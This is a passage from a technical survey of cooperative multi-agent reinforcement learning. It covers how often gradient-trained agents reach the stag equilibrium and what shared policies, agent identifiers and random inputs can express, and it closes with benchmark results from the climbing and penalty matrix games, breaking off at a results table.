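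Theorem 1 of Tang and colleagues states that if θ₁ and θ₂ start at independent, uniformly random values between 0 and 1, the hunters reach the stag equilibrium with a probability of at most

(2ε + ε²)/(1 + ε)².

The proof takes only a few lines. The first hunter's gradient is

θ₂(a − b) − (1 − θ₂)(d − c) = (d − c)[(1 + ε)θ₂ − 1].

The first hunter's gradient is positive only if θ₂ is above m = 1/(1 + ε), and the second hunter's is positive only if θ₁ is above m. If both start below m, both probabilities fall and stay below m, so the hunters end up at hare. Two uniform draws are both below m with probability m², so the chance of success is at most 1 − m², which equals the bound.

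Tang and colleagues use the payoffs a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 with several values of c. Lowering c from −5 to −20 reduces ε from 1/6 to 1/21 and the bound from 26.5% to 8.9%.

### The exact chance

The bound counts every start with at least one hunter above m as a possible success, but many of these starts also fail. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Tang and colleagues, gives the exact chance when both hunters take small steps of equal size. Their probabilities then change at the rates

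dθ₁/dt = K(θ₂ − m) and dθ₂/dt = K(θ₁ − m), where K = a − b + d − c.

Adding the two equations shows that θ₁ + θ₂ − 2m grows in proportion to itself. If it starts above zero it rises, and if it starts below zero it falls. Subtracting them shows that the gap between θ₁ and θ₂ shrinks, so both hunters end up on the same side of m. The line that separates success from failure is therefore the straight diagonal θ₁ + θ₂ = 2m. Since m is above one half, the successful starts form a triangle in the corner near (1, 1) with two sides of length 2(1 − m). Its area is

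2(1 − m)² = 2ε²/(1 + ε)².

This gives a chance of 4.1% at c = −5 and 0.4% at c = −20. Half of each triangle is the square in which both hunters start above m. In the other half, one hunter starts below m, but the other leans towards stag strongly enough to compensate.

Succeeding by restarting takes more attempts than the bound alone implies. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of restarts must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. For small ε, the exact chance of success per attempt is about 2ε², so the number grows in proportion to 1/ε². At c = −20, the hunters need 242 attempts on average for one success, whereas the bound would allow one success in about 11.

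The chance also depends on how the hunters learn. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, solved a stag hunt with ε = 1/2 for replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. In this model, an action's probability grows in proportion to both its current value and the action's advantage over the current average. They found that 26.4% of uniformly random starts lead to stag, against 22.2% for direct gradient ascent. They also proved that the starts leading to the unstable equilibrium, in which both hunters keep randomising, have zero area, so a random start ends at stag or hare with probability one.

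For the softmax update, the dividing line is a curve, and one can calculate the area numerically. The first row below is the stag hunt that Christianos and colleagues use. In every column, θ₁ and θ₂ start at uniformly random values.

| Payoffs a, b, d, c | ε | Upper bound from Theorem 1 | Exact chance, direct | Approximate chance, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 55.6% | 22.2% | 30% |
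| 4, 3, 1, −5 | 1/6 | 26.5% | 4.1% | 10% |
| 4, 3, 1, −20 | 1/21 | 8.9% | 0.4% | 2% |

Softmax hunters succeed more often because their probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1. A hunter who starts out almost certain to play stag stays that way for longer, which gives the partner time to switch to stag. Unequal step sizes also help. If one hunter learns much faster, it settles on its best reply before the slower one has moved. The chance of success is then 1 − m for direct gradient ascent, or 14% at c = −5 and 4.5% at c = −20. A harsher penalty lowers the chance of success in every version.

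### What a common reward changes

Suppose each hunter instead receives the sum of both payoffs, a scheme that Peysakhovich and Lerer studied earlier. At c = −5, the team then gets 8 for two stags, 2 for two hares and −2 for a mismatch. A hunter's gradient points towards stag if the partner plays stag more than 2/7 of the time, and the same calculation gives an 84% chance of reaching the stag equilibrium. At c = −20, the team gets −17 for a mismatch, so the threshold rises to 19/44 and the chance falls to 63%.

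The improvement is large because the original gradients depend only on the differences a − b and d − c. The hunters therefore learn exactly as they would in a common-reward game that pays a − b for two stags, d − c for two hares and 0 for a mismatch. At c = −5, those rewards are 1 and 6, so hare is the better equilibrium of that game. In Leonardos and colleagues' terms, the potential is highest at hare. Even an algorithm that always found the maximum of the potential would lead the hunters to the outcome they both like less.

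The calculation extends to every common-reward game with two agents, two actions each and two strict equilibria. Let the equilibria be worth x and y, with x > y. Let p be the reward when only A plays its part in the better equilibrium, and q the reward when only B does. If A and B play those parts with probabilities α and β, their gradients are

∂J/∂α = Dβ − (y − p) and ∂J/∂β = Dα − (y − q), where D = x + y − p − q.

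With small steps of equal size, the dividing line is again a diagonal. The agents end at the worse equilibrium if α + β starts below

s = (2y − p − q)/(x + y − p − q).

Because x is larger than y, s is always below 1. The starts that fail form a triangle of area s²/2, which is less than one half, so more than half of all starts reach the better equilibrium. Harsher penalties push s towards 1 and the chance of success down towards 50%. In the game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 that Zhang and colleagues use, s is 2/3 and 22% of starts fail.

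Softmax agents with equal step sizes also succeed from more than half of all starts. This follows from pairing each start (α, β) with its mirror image (1 − β, 1 − α). At the mirror image, each agent's gradient towards the better equilibrium is larger than the other agent's gradient towards the worse one at the original start. So if the original start leads to the worse equilibrium, its mirror image leads to the better one.

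If the worse equilibrium has a reward of at least zero, the final reward averaged over random starts is more than half of the best reward. Panageas and Piliouras prove a tighter limit for replicator dynamics when mismatched actions give zero reward. The best reward is then at most about 1.21 times the average final reward, however much the two equilibria differ in reward.

How often random starts succeed depends on the agents' relative step sizes. Suppose the team gets 2 at the better equilibrium, 1 at the other, 0 if only A plays its part in the better one, and −9 if only B does. With equal step sizes, 58% of starts reach the better equilibrium. If B learns much faster than A, B moves toward the better equilibrium only when A starts out playing its part more than 5/6 of the time, so only 17% of starts succeed.

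Thus, when two agents share a reward, have two actions each and learn at the same rate, at most half of random starts fail. This fits the earlier result that, when the partner chooses at random, the worse action has the higher average reward for at most one of the two agents. Relative overgeneralisation can therefore draw every agent away from the best joint action only if there is a third action or a third agent.

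Gradient ascent can end at a suboptimal joint action with only three agents and two actions each. In one such game, the team gets 10 if all three agents take a risky action, −10 if exactly two do, 0 if only one does and 5 if none do. If each agent starts by choosing between the two actions with equal probability, the risky action averages −2.5 and the safe one −1.25, so all three agents move towards the safe action and end at 5 instead of 10.

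### Beyond two actions

The basins are much harder to measure with three or more actions. For two agents with two actions each, the exact boundary between basins can be drawn because one quantity stays constant along every learning path. In the stag hunt with direct gradient ascent, that quantity is (θ₁ − m)² − (θ₂ − m)². *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) extends the idea to games with more actions, but only as a one-sided test. Every start that passes the test leads to the chosen equilibrium, but a start that fails may still lead there.

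The test can detect starts in which one agent's high probability of playing its target action makes up for the other's low probability. In one of Hirota's games, each player has four actions, one of which belongs to the target equilibrium. The first player initially plays its target action only 10% of the time, and the second 96%. The second player's probability falls at first, but the test proves that both players end at the target.

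Hirota also measured how much of the basin the test finds in random games. For each number of actions, Hirota used 100 games, each with 2,000 random starts and a randomly chosen strict equilibrium as the target.

| Actions per player | Starts that reach the target | Starts that pass the basic test | Starts that pass at least one of 16 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
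| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The second column doesn't estimate how often cooperating agents succeed, because the players in these games don't share a reward and the target isn't necessarily the best equilibrium. The figures do show how quickly the exact method becomes less useful as games grow. For games the size of the climbing game, finding the full size of a basin requires simulating learning from many different starts.

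### Why new random seeds may not help

All of these percentages are based on the assumption that starting policies are spread evenly over the whole policy space. Tang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that random initialisation is standard in reinforcement learning. But this randomises the network's weights, and common initialisation schemes keep its outputs small, so every action starts with nearly the same probability. A new random seed therefore changes the starting policy very little, even though it changes the weights a great deal.

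Agents that start near uniform play can succeed much more or less often than the size of the basin suggests. In the stag hunt, uniform play lies on the hare side of the diagonal for every ε below 1. At c = −5, hunters who start close to uniform play and follow exact gradients fail essentially every time, although 4.1% of all possible starts succeed. With the summed reward, uniform play lies on the stag side, so nearly all of these hunters succeed, compared with 84% of all possible starts.

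In Ye and colleagues' example game, the three actions have average payoffs of −16.7, −18.3 and −19.7 against a partner who plays uniformly at random. The action with the highest average is part of the best joint action, so agents that start near uniform play move towards that joint action, unlike in the climbing game. This happens even though the game has −30 penalties and some other starting policies lead to worse joint actions.

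Repeated training runs with different seeds therefore mostly measure the effect of sampling noise around a single starting policy. To measure the size of a basin, researchers have to vary the initial action probabilities, for example by setting different biases in the network's output layer.

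## What a team sharing one policy can and cannot learn

So far each agent has had its own policy. If all agents instead share one policy with two actions, the team has only one probability to learn, and a short calculation shows exactly which starting values lead to the best joint action. The following example does not come from a published paper.

Three agents share a policy under which each acts with probability t. The team earns 10 if all three act. Otherwise it loses p for each agent that acted, so it gets 0 if nobody acts, −p if one agent acts alone and −2p if two do. All three act with probability t³. On average 3t agents act, and 3t³ of that average comes from the occasions when all three do, so the expected loss is p(3t − 3t³). The expected reward is therefore

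J(t) = 10t³ − p(3t − 3t³) = (10 + 3p)t³ − 3pt.

The slope of the team's expected reward with respect to t is 3[(10 + 3p)t² − p], which is positive only when t is above √(p/(10 + 3p)). Gradient ascent raises t to 1 if it starts above this threshold, and the team earns 10, but from below the threshold the agents gradually stop acting and the team earns 0. Softmax policies have the same threshold as agents that adjust t directly, because there is only one number to learn and the gradient can only raise or lower it.

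If t starts at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, the team succeeds 72% of the time at p = 1, 50% at p = 10 and 43% at p = 100. The success rate never falls below 42%, however large the penalty. But networks usually start near uniform play, and from t = 0.5 gradient ascent fails whenever p exceeds 10.

With n agents, the expected reward is (10 + np)tⁿ − npt, and the threshold is [p/(10 + np)] to the power 1/(n − 1). The percentages below are the chances of success when the starting value of t is chosen uniformly at random.

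| Agents | p = 1 | p = 10 | p = 100 | Very large p | Penalty above which t = 0.5 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 67% | 52% | 50% | none |
| 3 | 72% | 50% | 43% | 42% | 10 |
| 10 | 28% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | about 10⁻²⁹ |

Two agents that start at t = 0.5 always succeed. With ten agents at t = 0.5, an agent's nine partners all act only once in 512 times, so acting almost always incurs the penalty p. Even a penalty of a few hundredths is then enough to make the gradient lower t.

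If three agents with independent policies all start at the same t, each has the gradient (10 + 3p)t² − p. With exact gradients, their policies therefore stay identical and reach the same end point as a shared policy. This means sharing does not cause the failure. It only rules out starts in which the agents differ.

### Local optima are Nash equilibria

In this example, gradient ascent ends with either everyone acting or nobody acting, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to common-reward games that are symmetric, meaning that the expected reward stays the same when agents exchange policies. If no small change to the shared policy, made by all agents at once, can raise the reward, then no agent can raise it by deviating alone, however far it deviates.

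The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared policy is a local optimum, but one agent could raise the expected reward by switching to some action while the others kept the policy. Let every agent instead shift a small probability ε onto that action. With n agents, the chance that exactly one agent's action changes is roughly proportional to nε, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from simultaneous ones. A small change therefore improves the shared policy, so it was not a local optimum.

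The converse of the theorem is false, since a shared policy can be a Nash equilibrium without being a local optimum. Suppose two taxis each choose between two places, and earn 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. If both choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is the worst shared policy, and the taxis would do better if both favored the same place even slightly.

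The theorem also requires a symmetric game, and the climbing game is not symmetric: (a2, b1) gives a reward of 6 but (a1, b2) gives 0. If the two agents share a policy anyway, a0 and b0 always have the same probability, as do the other two pairs. Starting from uniform play, exact gradient updates lead them to (a2, b2), which gives a reward of 5. B could gain 1 by switching to b1, but A would lose 5 by switching to a1. The shared update adds these effects together, so the agents stay at (a2, b2) even though it is not a Nash equilibrium. Independent agents go on to reach a reward of 7.

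Small departures from a common reward do less damage. Emmons and colleagues show that if every payoff changes by at most ε, no agent can gain more than 2ε by deviating from a local optimum of the original game. Their proof requires that agents can move a little probability onto a single action. A Gaussian policy over continuous actions can't do this, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it.

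Reaching one of these equilibria may also take a long time. A computer can find a Nash equilibrium of a common-reward game by picking the largest entry in the payoff table. Finding one that respects the game's symmetries is harder. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves that this problem is complete for CLS, a class of problems that local search solves, though not necessarily quickly. The problem is CLS-complete even for symmetric games with five players, and concurrent work by Ghosh and Hollender proves the same for two players.

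### What happens when the agents stop sharing

A team could train a shared policy first and then let each agent's copy learn separately. Whether this helps depends on whether the shared policy randomises.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If a shared policy sends each taxi home with probability t, the expected reward is 1 + 2t(1 − t), which peaks at 1.5 when both taxis toss a fair coin. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the expected reward is 1.5 whatever the other does. But if one taxi goes home slightly more than half the time, the team earns more on average if the other goes to work. Once the taxis have separate policies, small changes to both can therefore raise the expected reward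 from 1.5 to 2.

Under their second theorem, a local optimum among shared policies remains a local optimum when the agents can use separate policies if and only if it is deterministic, except in games with certain ties. In one such game, the team gets 1 whenever either agent plays a, slightly more than 1 if one plays b and the other c, and −10 if both play b or both play c. Always playing a is deterministic and is the best shared policy. But agents with separate policies can improve on it if one shifts a little probability to b and the other a little to c, because the team still gets 1 when only one of them deviates from a and slightly more when both do.

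A second example has ten robots, each choosing a, b or c. They earn 1 if all play a, 1 + ε if exactly one plays b and the rest play c, and 0 otherwise. Under a shared policy, their best chance of earning the larger reward is 39%, which they get when each plays b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise. The best shared policy is therefore to always play a, unless the larger reward exceeds about 2.6. Separate policies could assign b to one robot and c to the rest, but switching to them does not help the robots move away from always playing a by small steps, because that policy is deterministic. The agents in the opening example are in the same position once none of them acts.

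Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate test games, to find out how often the best shared policy randomises. They generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. In the RandomGame class, payoffs are drawn uniformly between −100 and 100. In the CoordinationGame class, the payoff is between 0 and 100 if all players choose the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise. For each game, they ran a general-purpose optimiser and the replicator dynamics ten times each from random shared policies and treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum.

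The best shared policy randomised in 36% to 60% of RandomGames, depending on the size of the game, so it was unstable once the agents could follow different policies. In these cases, Emmons and colleagues made tiny worst-case changes to the agents' payoffs and then let all agents switch to their best replies at once. The original common reward fell by 56% to 90% on average. In CoordinationGames, the best shared policy was always deterministic.

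The optimiser did not reliably find the best result. The table below compares how often a single run found it in CoordinationGames with the chance of picking the best coordinated outcome at random.

| Actions | Two players | Five players | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 36% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 25% | 20% |

With five players, local search did only a little better than chance. The replicator dynamics gave similar results. In RandomGames, single runs of either method succeeded more than 90% of the time in the smallest games but only about 30% of the time with five players and five actions. In every setting, at least one of ten runs found the best result in 87% or more of the games. But these runs started from policies spread over the whole space, and new random seeds for a neural network rarely vary the starting policy that much.

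### The penalty game's safe outcome

The guarantees don't cover how good the end point is. In Claus and Boutilier's version of the penalty game, the agents earn 2 when both play their middle action. Always playing this way is a Nash equilibrium and a local optimum among shared policies. Because it is deterministic, it remains a local optimum when the agents stop sharing a policy. The best shared policy, in which both agents always play the same outer action, earns 10. Starting from uniform play, a shared policy trained with exact gradients ends up earning 2 whenever k is below −8, and so do independent policies.

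In the relabelled version that Papoudakis and colleagues use, a reward of 10 requires one agent to play its first action and the other its third. Suppose a shared policy plays the three actions with probabilities x, y and z. The expected reward is then

kx² + 2y² + kz² + 20xz.

The best shared policy is either to toss a coin between the two outer actions, which earns (10 + k)/2 on average, or to always play the middle one, which earns 2. Its value is 5 when k is 0, falls to 2 when k reaches −6, and stays at 2 for harsher penalties.

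At k = −100, a shared policy may thus end with a payoff of 2 on either table, but for different reasons. On Claus and Boutilier's table, one shared policy earns 10, but the gradient led the learner away from it, so a better starting point would help. On the relabelled table, the learner found the best shared policy, so a better starting point would make no difference.

### When no shared policy can express the best joint action

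*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) isolates this problem in the XOR game. Two agents each choose between two actions and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If a shared policy plays the first action with probability α, the agents differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is never more than one half. The best joint action earns 1, so sharing a policy halves the best achievable expected reward.

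In this game, the gradient moves α towards one half from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. One half is the best a shared policy can do, so learning succeeds, and more trials, exact gradients or smaller penalties would not lead to a better α.

Agents with independent policies can earn the full reward by settling on different actions. If both start with a probability of exactly one half for each action, their true gradients are zero, but Fu and colleagues point out that noisy gradient estimates let them escape. Once sampling noise makes one agent more likely to choose an action, the other agent's gradient points towards the opposite one. The same noise can spoil learning in other settings.

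*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the fraction of the best reward a team can earn with a shared policy can shrink exponentially as the team grows. In the paper's example, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. A shared policy that plays 0 with probability θ earns 2θ^(n/2)(1 − θ)^(n/2) on average, which is largest at θ = ½. The best shared policy therefore earns only 2/2ⁿ of the best reward, which is half with two agents, an eighth with four and 1/512 with ten.

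The loss is this large because particular agents must take particular actions. If the team earned 1 for any even split, ten agents tossing coins would succeed in 252 of 1,024 cases, about 25%. In Fu and colleagues' permutation game, n agents each choose one of n actions, and the team earns 1 if all the actions differ, regardless of which agent takes which. A shared policy does best by choosing uniformly at random, which succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, or 22% with three agents, 9% with four and 0.04% with ten. With four or more agents, a shared policy loses more in this game than in Kuba and colleagues' game.

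A team can sometimes reach the best joint action by sharing policies only within subgroups. Emmons and colleagues describe four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two at neighbouring corners. The team scores 2 for each group that can get both food and drink, 1 for each that can get only drink, and 0 for each that can't get drink. If all four butlers share one policy, the best they can do is each hold drink with a probability of about 59%, which gives an average of 1.66 per group. If only butlers at opposite corners share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and the team scores 2 for every group.

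Whether a shared policy loses anything depends on the reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) compares the best reward agents can earn when all divide their effort among tasks identically with the best they can earn when they may differ. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team earns the average score. Identical agents earn at most ½, while two specialists earn 1. If a task's score is instead the average effort, specialising gains nothing. In general, identical agents lose nothing if task scores favour effort spread evenly across agents. If task scores favour effort concentrated in a few agents and the team's reward strictly increases with each score, identical agents earn less than agents that may differ, unless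 the best identical division puts all effort into one task.

According to *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (2024), a convex team problem with many identical decision-makers has an optimal policy that is the same for everyone. For non-convex problems, the paper proves only that some optimal policy is exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the decision-makers leaves the joint distribution unchanged. An equal mixture of the two winning outcomes in the XOR game is exchangeable, but agents drawing independently from one policy can't produce it.

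### Agent identifiers

If a shared network receives each agent's index as an input, it can assign different actions to agents 1 and 2 in the XOR game, so it can represent the best joint action. In *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), Fu and colleagues write that the permutation game requires agent-specific policies, which can use either an agent identifier or separate parameters.

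Interchangeable agents may still need identifiers, because they may have to act differently. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) defines two agents as the same type if some permitted relabelling exchanges them and, for every policy, relabelling the policy relabels its values in the same way. The two XOR agents are of the same type by this definition, yet they must act differently to win.

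Fu and colleagues tested identifiers in Bridge, a small grid game in which two agents must cross a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. One must step aside for the other, and both lose reward while they are away from their destinations. A shared policy without an identifier finished with a score of −0.64. With an identifier, it reached the optimum of −0.48 in all three runs, as did separate policies. Identifiers also helped on most of the StarCraft maps tested.

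A network may still fail to learn a joint action that it can express. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained teams with REINFORCE in two repeated games, one that rewards distinct actions and one that rewards identical ones. Agents could observe the team's earlier actions. The table gives average rewards over ten runs, out of a maximum of 1.

| Agents | Distinct: separate | Distinct: shared | Distinct: shared with identifier | Identical: separate | Identical: shared | Identical: shared with identifier |
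|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Identifiers recovered only a small part of the performance lost to sharing when agents were rewarded for choosing distinct actions. When they were rewarded for choosing identical actions, sharing without identifiers worked perfectly at every team size, and adding an identifier made performance worse. Sharing clearly helps if the team only has to agree on one of several equally good matching actions. It is not enough if failed attempts are heavily penalized, as in the opening example, even though the best joint action there also requires everyone to do the same thing.

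Tessera and colleagues attribute the weak results with identifiers to conflicting gradients. When two agents have similar observations but different roles, their gradients push the shared weights in opposite directions. To test this, they removed the observations and left the identifier as the only input. The policy then did better at every team size in the game that rewards distinct actions, and the agents' gradients became almost perpendicular instead of opposed. Most tasks require observations, so they propose a second network that takes the identifier and produces separate policy weights for each agent.

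Identifiers do not correct a misleading gradient. In the opening example, identifiers let the three agents act with separate probabilities t₁, t₂ and t₃. The first agent's gradient is then (10 + 3p)t₂t₃ − p, and the other two agents' gradients have the same form. When p = 100 and all three probabilities are 0.5, each gradient is −22.5, so all three agents become less likely to act, as they did without identifiers.

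### Roles in the observations

Agents can also take different actions under a shared policy if they observe different things. For example, a robot near the door and one near the window can run the same program but do different jobs. Amir and colleagues found that the measured advantage of separate policies disappeared as they gave agents richer observations.

How much an observation helps depends on what it contains. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, two robots need a resource that only one can use. Each robot's need is equally likely to be high or low, and the resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. Each robot acts either cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

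Two robots that are always cautious earn 5 on average. If each robot knows only its own need, the best shared policy is to be aggressive one time in six when its need is high and cautious otherwise. This earns about 5.04 on average. Emmons and colleagues report 4.28, apparently because of an arithmetic error, since always being cautious earns more than that. If the robots can have separate policies, one can always be cautious while the other is aggressive whenever its need is high, which earns 5.25 on average.

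If both robots can see both needs, a shared policy can reach 5.5, the most any policy can earn. Each robot is aggressive only if its own need is high and the other's is low. The observations fully assign the roles here, but not at all in the XOR game, where both agents see the same thing.

Like identifiers, such observations let a shared policy express more joint actions but don't correct a misleading gradient. If the three agents in the opening example were told which of them stands on the left, acting would still not increase the expected reward when the other two usually fail to act.

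### Random inputs

Agents with identical observations and no identifiers can use random numbers to take on different roles, but only if they can see one another's numbers. A private random number adds nothing, because a policy that randomises already draws each agent's action independently. A coin toss that everyone sees doesn't solve the XOR game either, because the two agents still have identical action probabilities after each result, so they choose different actions at most half the time.

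If each agent draws its own random number and shows it to the team, the agent with the higher number can take the first action and the other agent the second. Both agents follow the same rule but always take different actions. Over many rounds, they play each of the two winning joint actions half the time, which no product policy can do.

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) built this idea into a network called Diamond Attention. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. When the attention part of the network combines information about other agents, each agent ignores those with lower numbers than its own. The agent with the highest number therefore acts without regard to the others, and the agent with the lowest takes all of them into account.

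Patil and colleagues prove that when identical agents play the XOR game or its larger versions with shared random bits, their chance of success equals the chance that they all draw different strings. Two agents with ten bits each draw the same string once in 1,024 times on average. If they draw continuous random numbers instead, the probability of a tie is zero.

In experiments on the XOR game, Diamond Attention won every round, both with two agents and two actions and with three agents and three actions. Standard methods such as MAPPO won 50% and 22% of rounds respectively when they sampled their actions, the same as random play, and never won when each agent took its most probable action. Diamond Attention fell to the same level when the researchers removed the rule about lower numbers or replaced it with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random. The agents needed an order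 that they could all work out, and noise alone did not provide one.

The word "necessary" in the title applies only when nothing else distinguishes the agents. An identifier would also let a shared policy express the solution, and judging by their scores, the standard methods seem to have run without one. The multi-agent transformer, in which agents choose in a fixed order and see earlier choices, also won every round in both games. The practical advantage of random ranks is that agents don't need permanent labels, so the number of agents can change. But a network trained with two agents and three actions never won when Patil and colleagues ran it with three agents.

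Training with five agents did not converge, even when Patil and colleagues added extra rewards to guide it. Random play earns the main reward only about 4% of the time in that game, so the agents rarely earn it. The network design lets agents express the best joint action, but they still have to discover it from a limited number of trials.

Random inputs also do not correct a misleading gradient. Suppose the three agents in the opening example all see the same signal, which has many possible values, and their shared policy keeps a separate probability t for each value. They could then avoid the penalty entirely by having either everyone or nobody act at each value. But the expected reward is now an average over separate copies of the same game, one for each value of the signal, and each t rises only if it starts above the original threshold. At p = 100, if each t started at a uniformly random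 probability, 43% of them would be above the threshold, and the designers could then fix the signal at a value where t had started that high. If the network instead starts with t close to 0.5 for every value, the agents learn to stop acting whatever signal they see.

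## Experiments in matrix games

Real agents estimate their gradients from a limited number of plays, and their algorithms have many more parts than the update rule analysed so far. Matrix games are small enough to check whether such agents settle on the predicted joint action.

### Success and the size of the penalty

Claus and Boutilier measured the effect of the penalty in 1998, using Q-learners. Each agent estimated the value of its actions from past rewards, then chose one at random, with a bias towards those with higher estimates. The bias was weak at first, so the agents explored widely. It grew until they nearly always chose the action with the highest estimate.

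In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k from 0 to −100 and averaged the results over 100 trials. The harsher the penalty, the less often the agents reached either of the joint actions worth 10. With k at −100, they were virtually certain to end at the middle joint action, worth 2. The published curve is for joint action learners, but independent learners showed the same general pattern.

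Agents with perfect estimates should switch abruptly from success to failure as k falls past −8, the threshold calculated earlier. Agents that explore only briefly have imperfect estimates, so some can succeed below the threshold and others can fail above it. Suppose an agent tries each action ten times against a random partner. At k = −10, an outer action has a true average of 0, below the middle action's two thirds, but its sample average is still higher about 40% of the time. At k = −100, this happens less than 2% of the time, because a single mismatch in ten tries makes the average negative. When Claus and Boutilier ran their ordinary learners at k = −10, some trials ended with a payoff of 10 and others with 2.

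In 2026, Garrido-Merchán connected this behaviour to risk dominance, an older idea from game theory. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Independent learners that explore tend to converge to it under a wide range of conditions, and Garrido-Merchán identifies this tendency with relative overgeneralisation. The paper's example is a game in which two agents earn K if they both play action 1, 0 if they both play action 0, and −P if they differ. But the best equilibrium in this game is also the risk-dominant one, because against a random partner action 1 averages (K − P)/2 and action 0 averages −P/2, so action 1 is better for any positive K. The two equilibria differ in the stag hunt, where hunters who make different choices get different rewards.

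### PPO in the stag hunt

In 2021, Tang and colleagues trained hunters with PPO on the stag hunt with payoffs a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1. They used four values of c, the payoff for hunting the stag alone, and ten random seeds. The hunters rarely learned to hunt the stag together, and their chance of doing so fell significantly as c became more negative. This agrees with the upper limit on success that Tang and colleagues had proved for the same game.

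The table lists the payoffs. Its last column gives the probability of a partner playing stag above which stag is the better choice.

| c | Stag against a random partner | Hare against a random partner | Partner must play stag more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 2 | 86% of the time |
| −20 | −8 | 2 | 95% |
| −50 | −23 | 2 | 98% |
| −100 | −48 | 2 | 99% |

Hunters that start near even odds fail under exact gradients, so the occasional successes must come from lucky batches of plays or unusual starting policies. Ten seeds are too few to measure success rates this low. If a method succeeded in 5% of runs, all ten runs would fail 60% of the time.

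### Nine algorithms on the same two games

The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, first released in 2020, includes both of Claus and Boutilier's games. Agents played the same payoff table 25 times per episode, so the maximum return was 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. Their observation never changed. The policy gradient algorithms that learn only from fresh data trained for 2.5 million plays. In the main results, agents shared one network that took an agent index as input, and each algorithm was run with five seeds.

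In the penalty game, all nine algorithms gave essentially the same result. Dividing the episode's return by 25 shows which joint action the agents learned.

| k | Outer action against a random partner | Middle action against a random partner | Return per episode | Reward per play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 250 | 10 |
| −25 | −5 | 0.7 | 50 | 2 |
| −50 | −13.3 | 0.7 | 50 | 2 |
| −75 | −21.7 | 0.7 | 50 | 2 |
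| −100 | −30 | 0.7 | 50 | 2 |

The agents found a best joint action when the outer actions had the higher average payoff, and otherwise settled on the middle action. Papoudakis and colleagues tested no penalties between 0 and −25, so their results are consistent with a threshold of −8 but don't show exactly where it is.

The runs at k = 0 also rule out the possibility that the agents failed because their network could not express the best joint action. On this version of the table, a shared policy without an agent index could earn at most 125 per episode, and these agents earned 250. The network and the good joint actions were the same at k = −25, and only the penalty had changed.

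Noise is also an unlikely explanation. If chance had decided the outcome, some seeds would have succeeded and others failed, but the five seeds agreed almost perfectly. The benchmark also reports each algorithm's best of 100 evaluations during training, rather than its last, so the average return at k = −25 and below never rose above 50. The agents therefore probably did not learn the better joint action and then lose it.

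The climbing game produced more varied results. Four of the nine algorithms are standard actor-critic methods: IPPO, MAPPO and the simpler IA2C and MAA2C. COMA, another policy gradient method, compares an agent's action with its alternatives while holding the partners' actions fixed. IQL is independent Q-learning, and VDN and QMIX estimate the value of a joint action by combining values for individual actions.

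If each run repeated one joint action throughout, we can work out how the individual runs ended from the published averages and spreads. For example, IQL's average of 195 with a spread of 67.82 fits only one combination of five runs, with two at 275, one at 175 and two at 125. Papoudakis and colleagues label the spreads as 95% confidence intervals, but they match the standard deviations of these combinations exactly.

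| Algorithm | Average return | Runs at 11 per play | Runs at 7 | Runs at 6 | Runs at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
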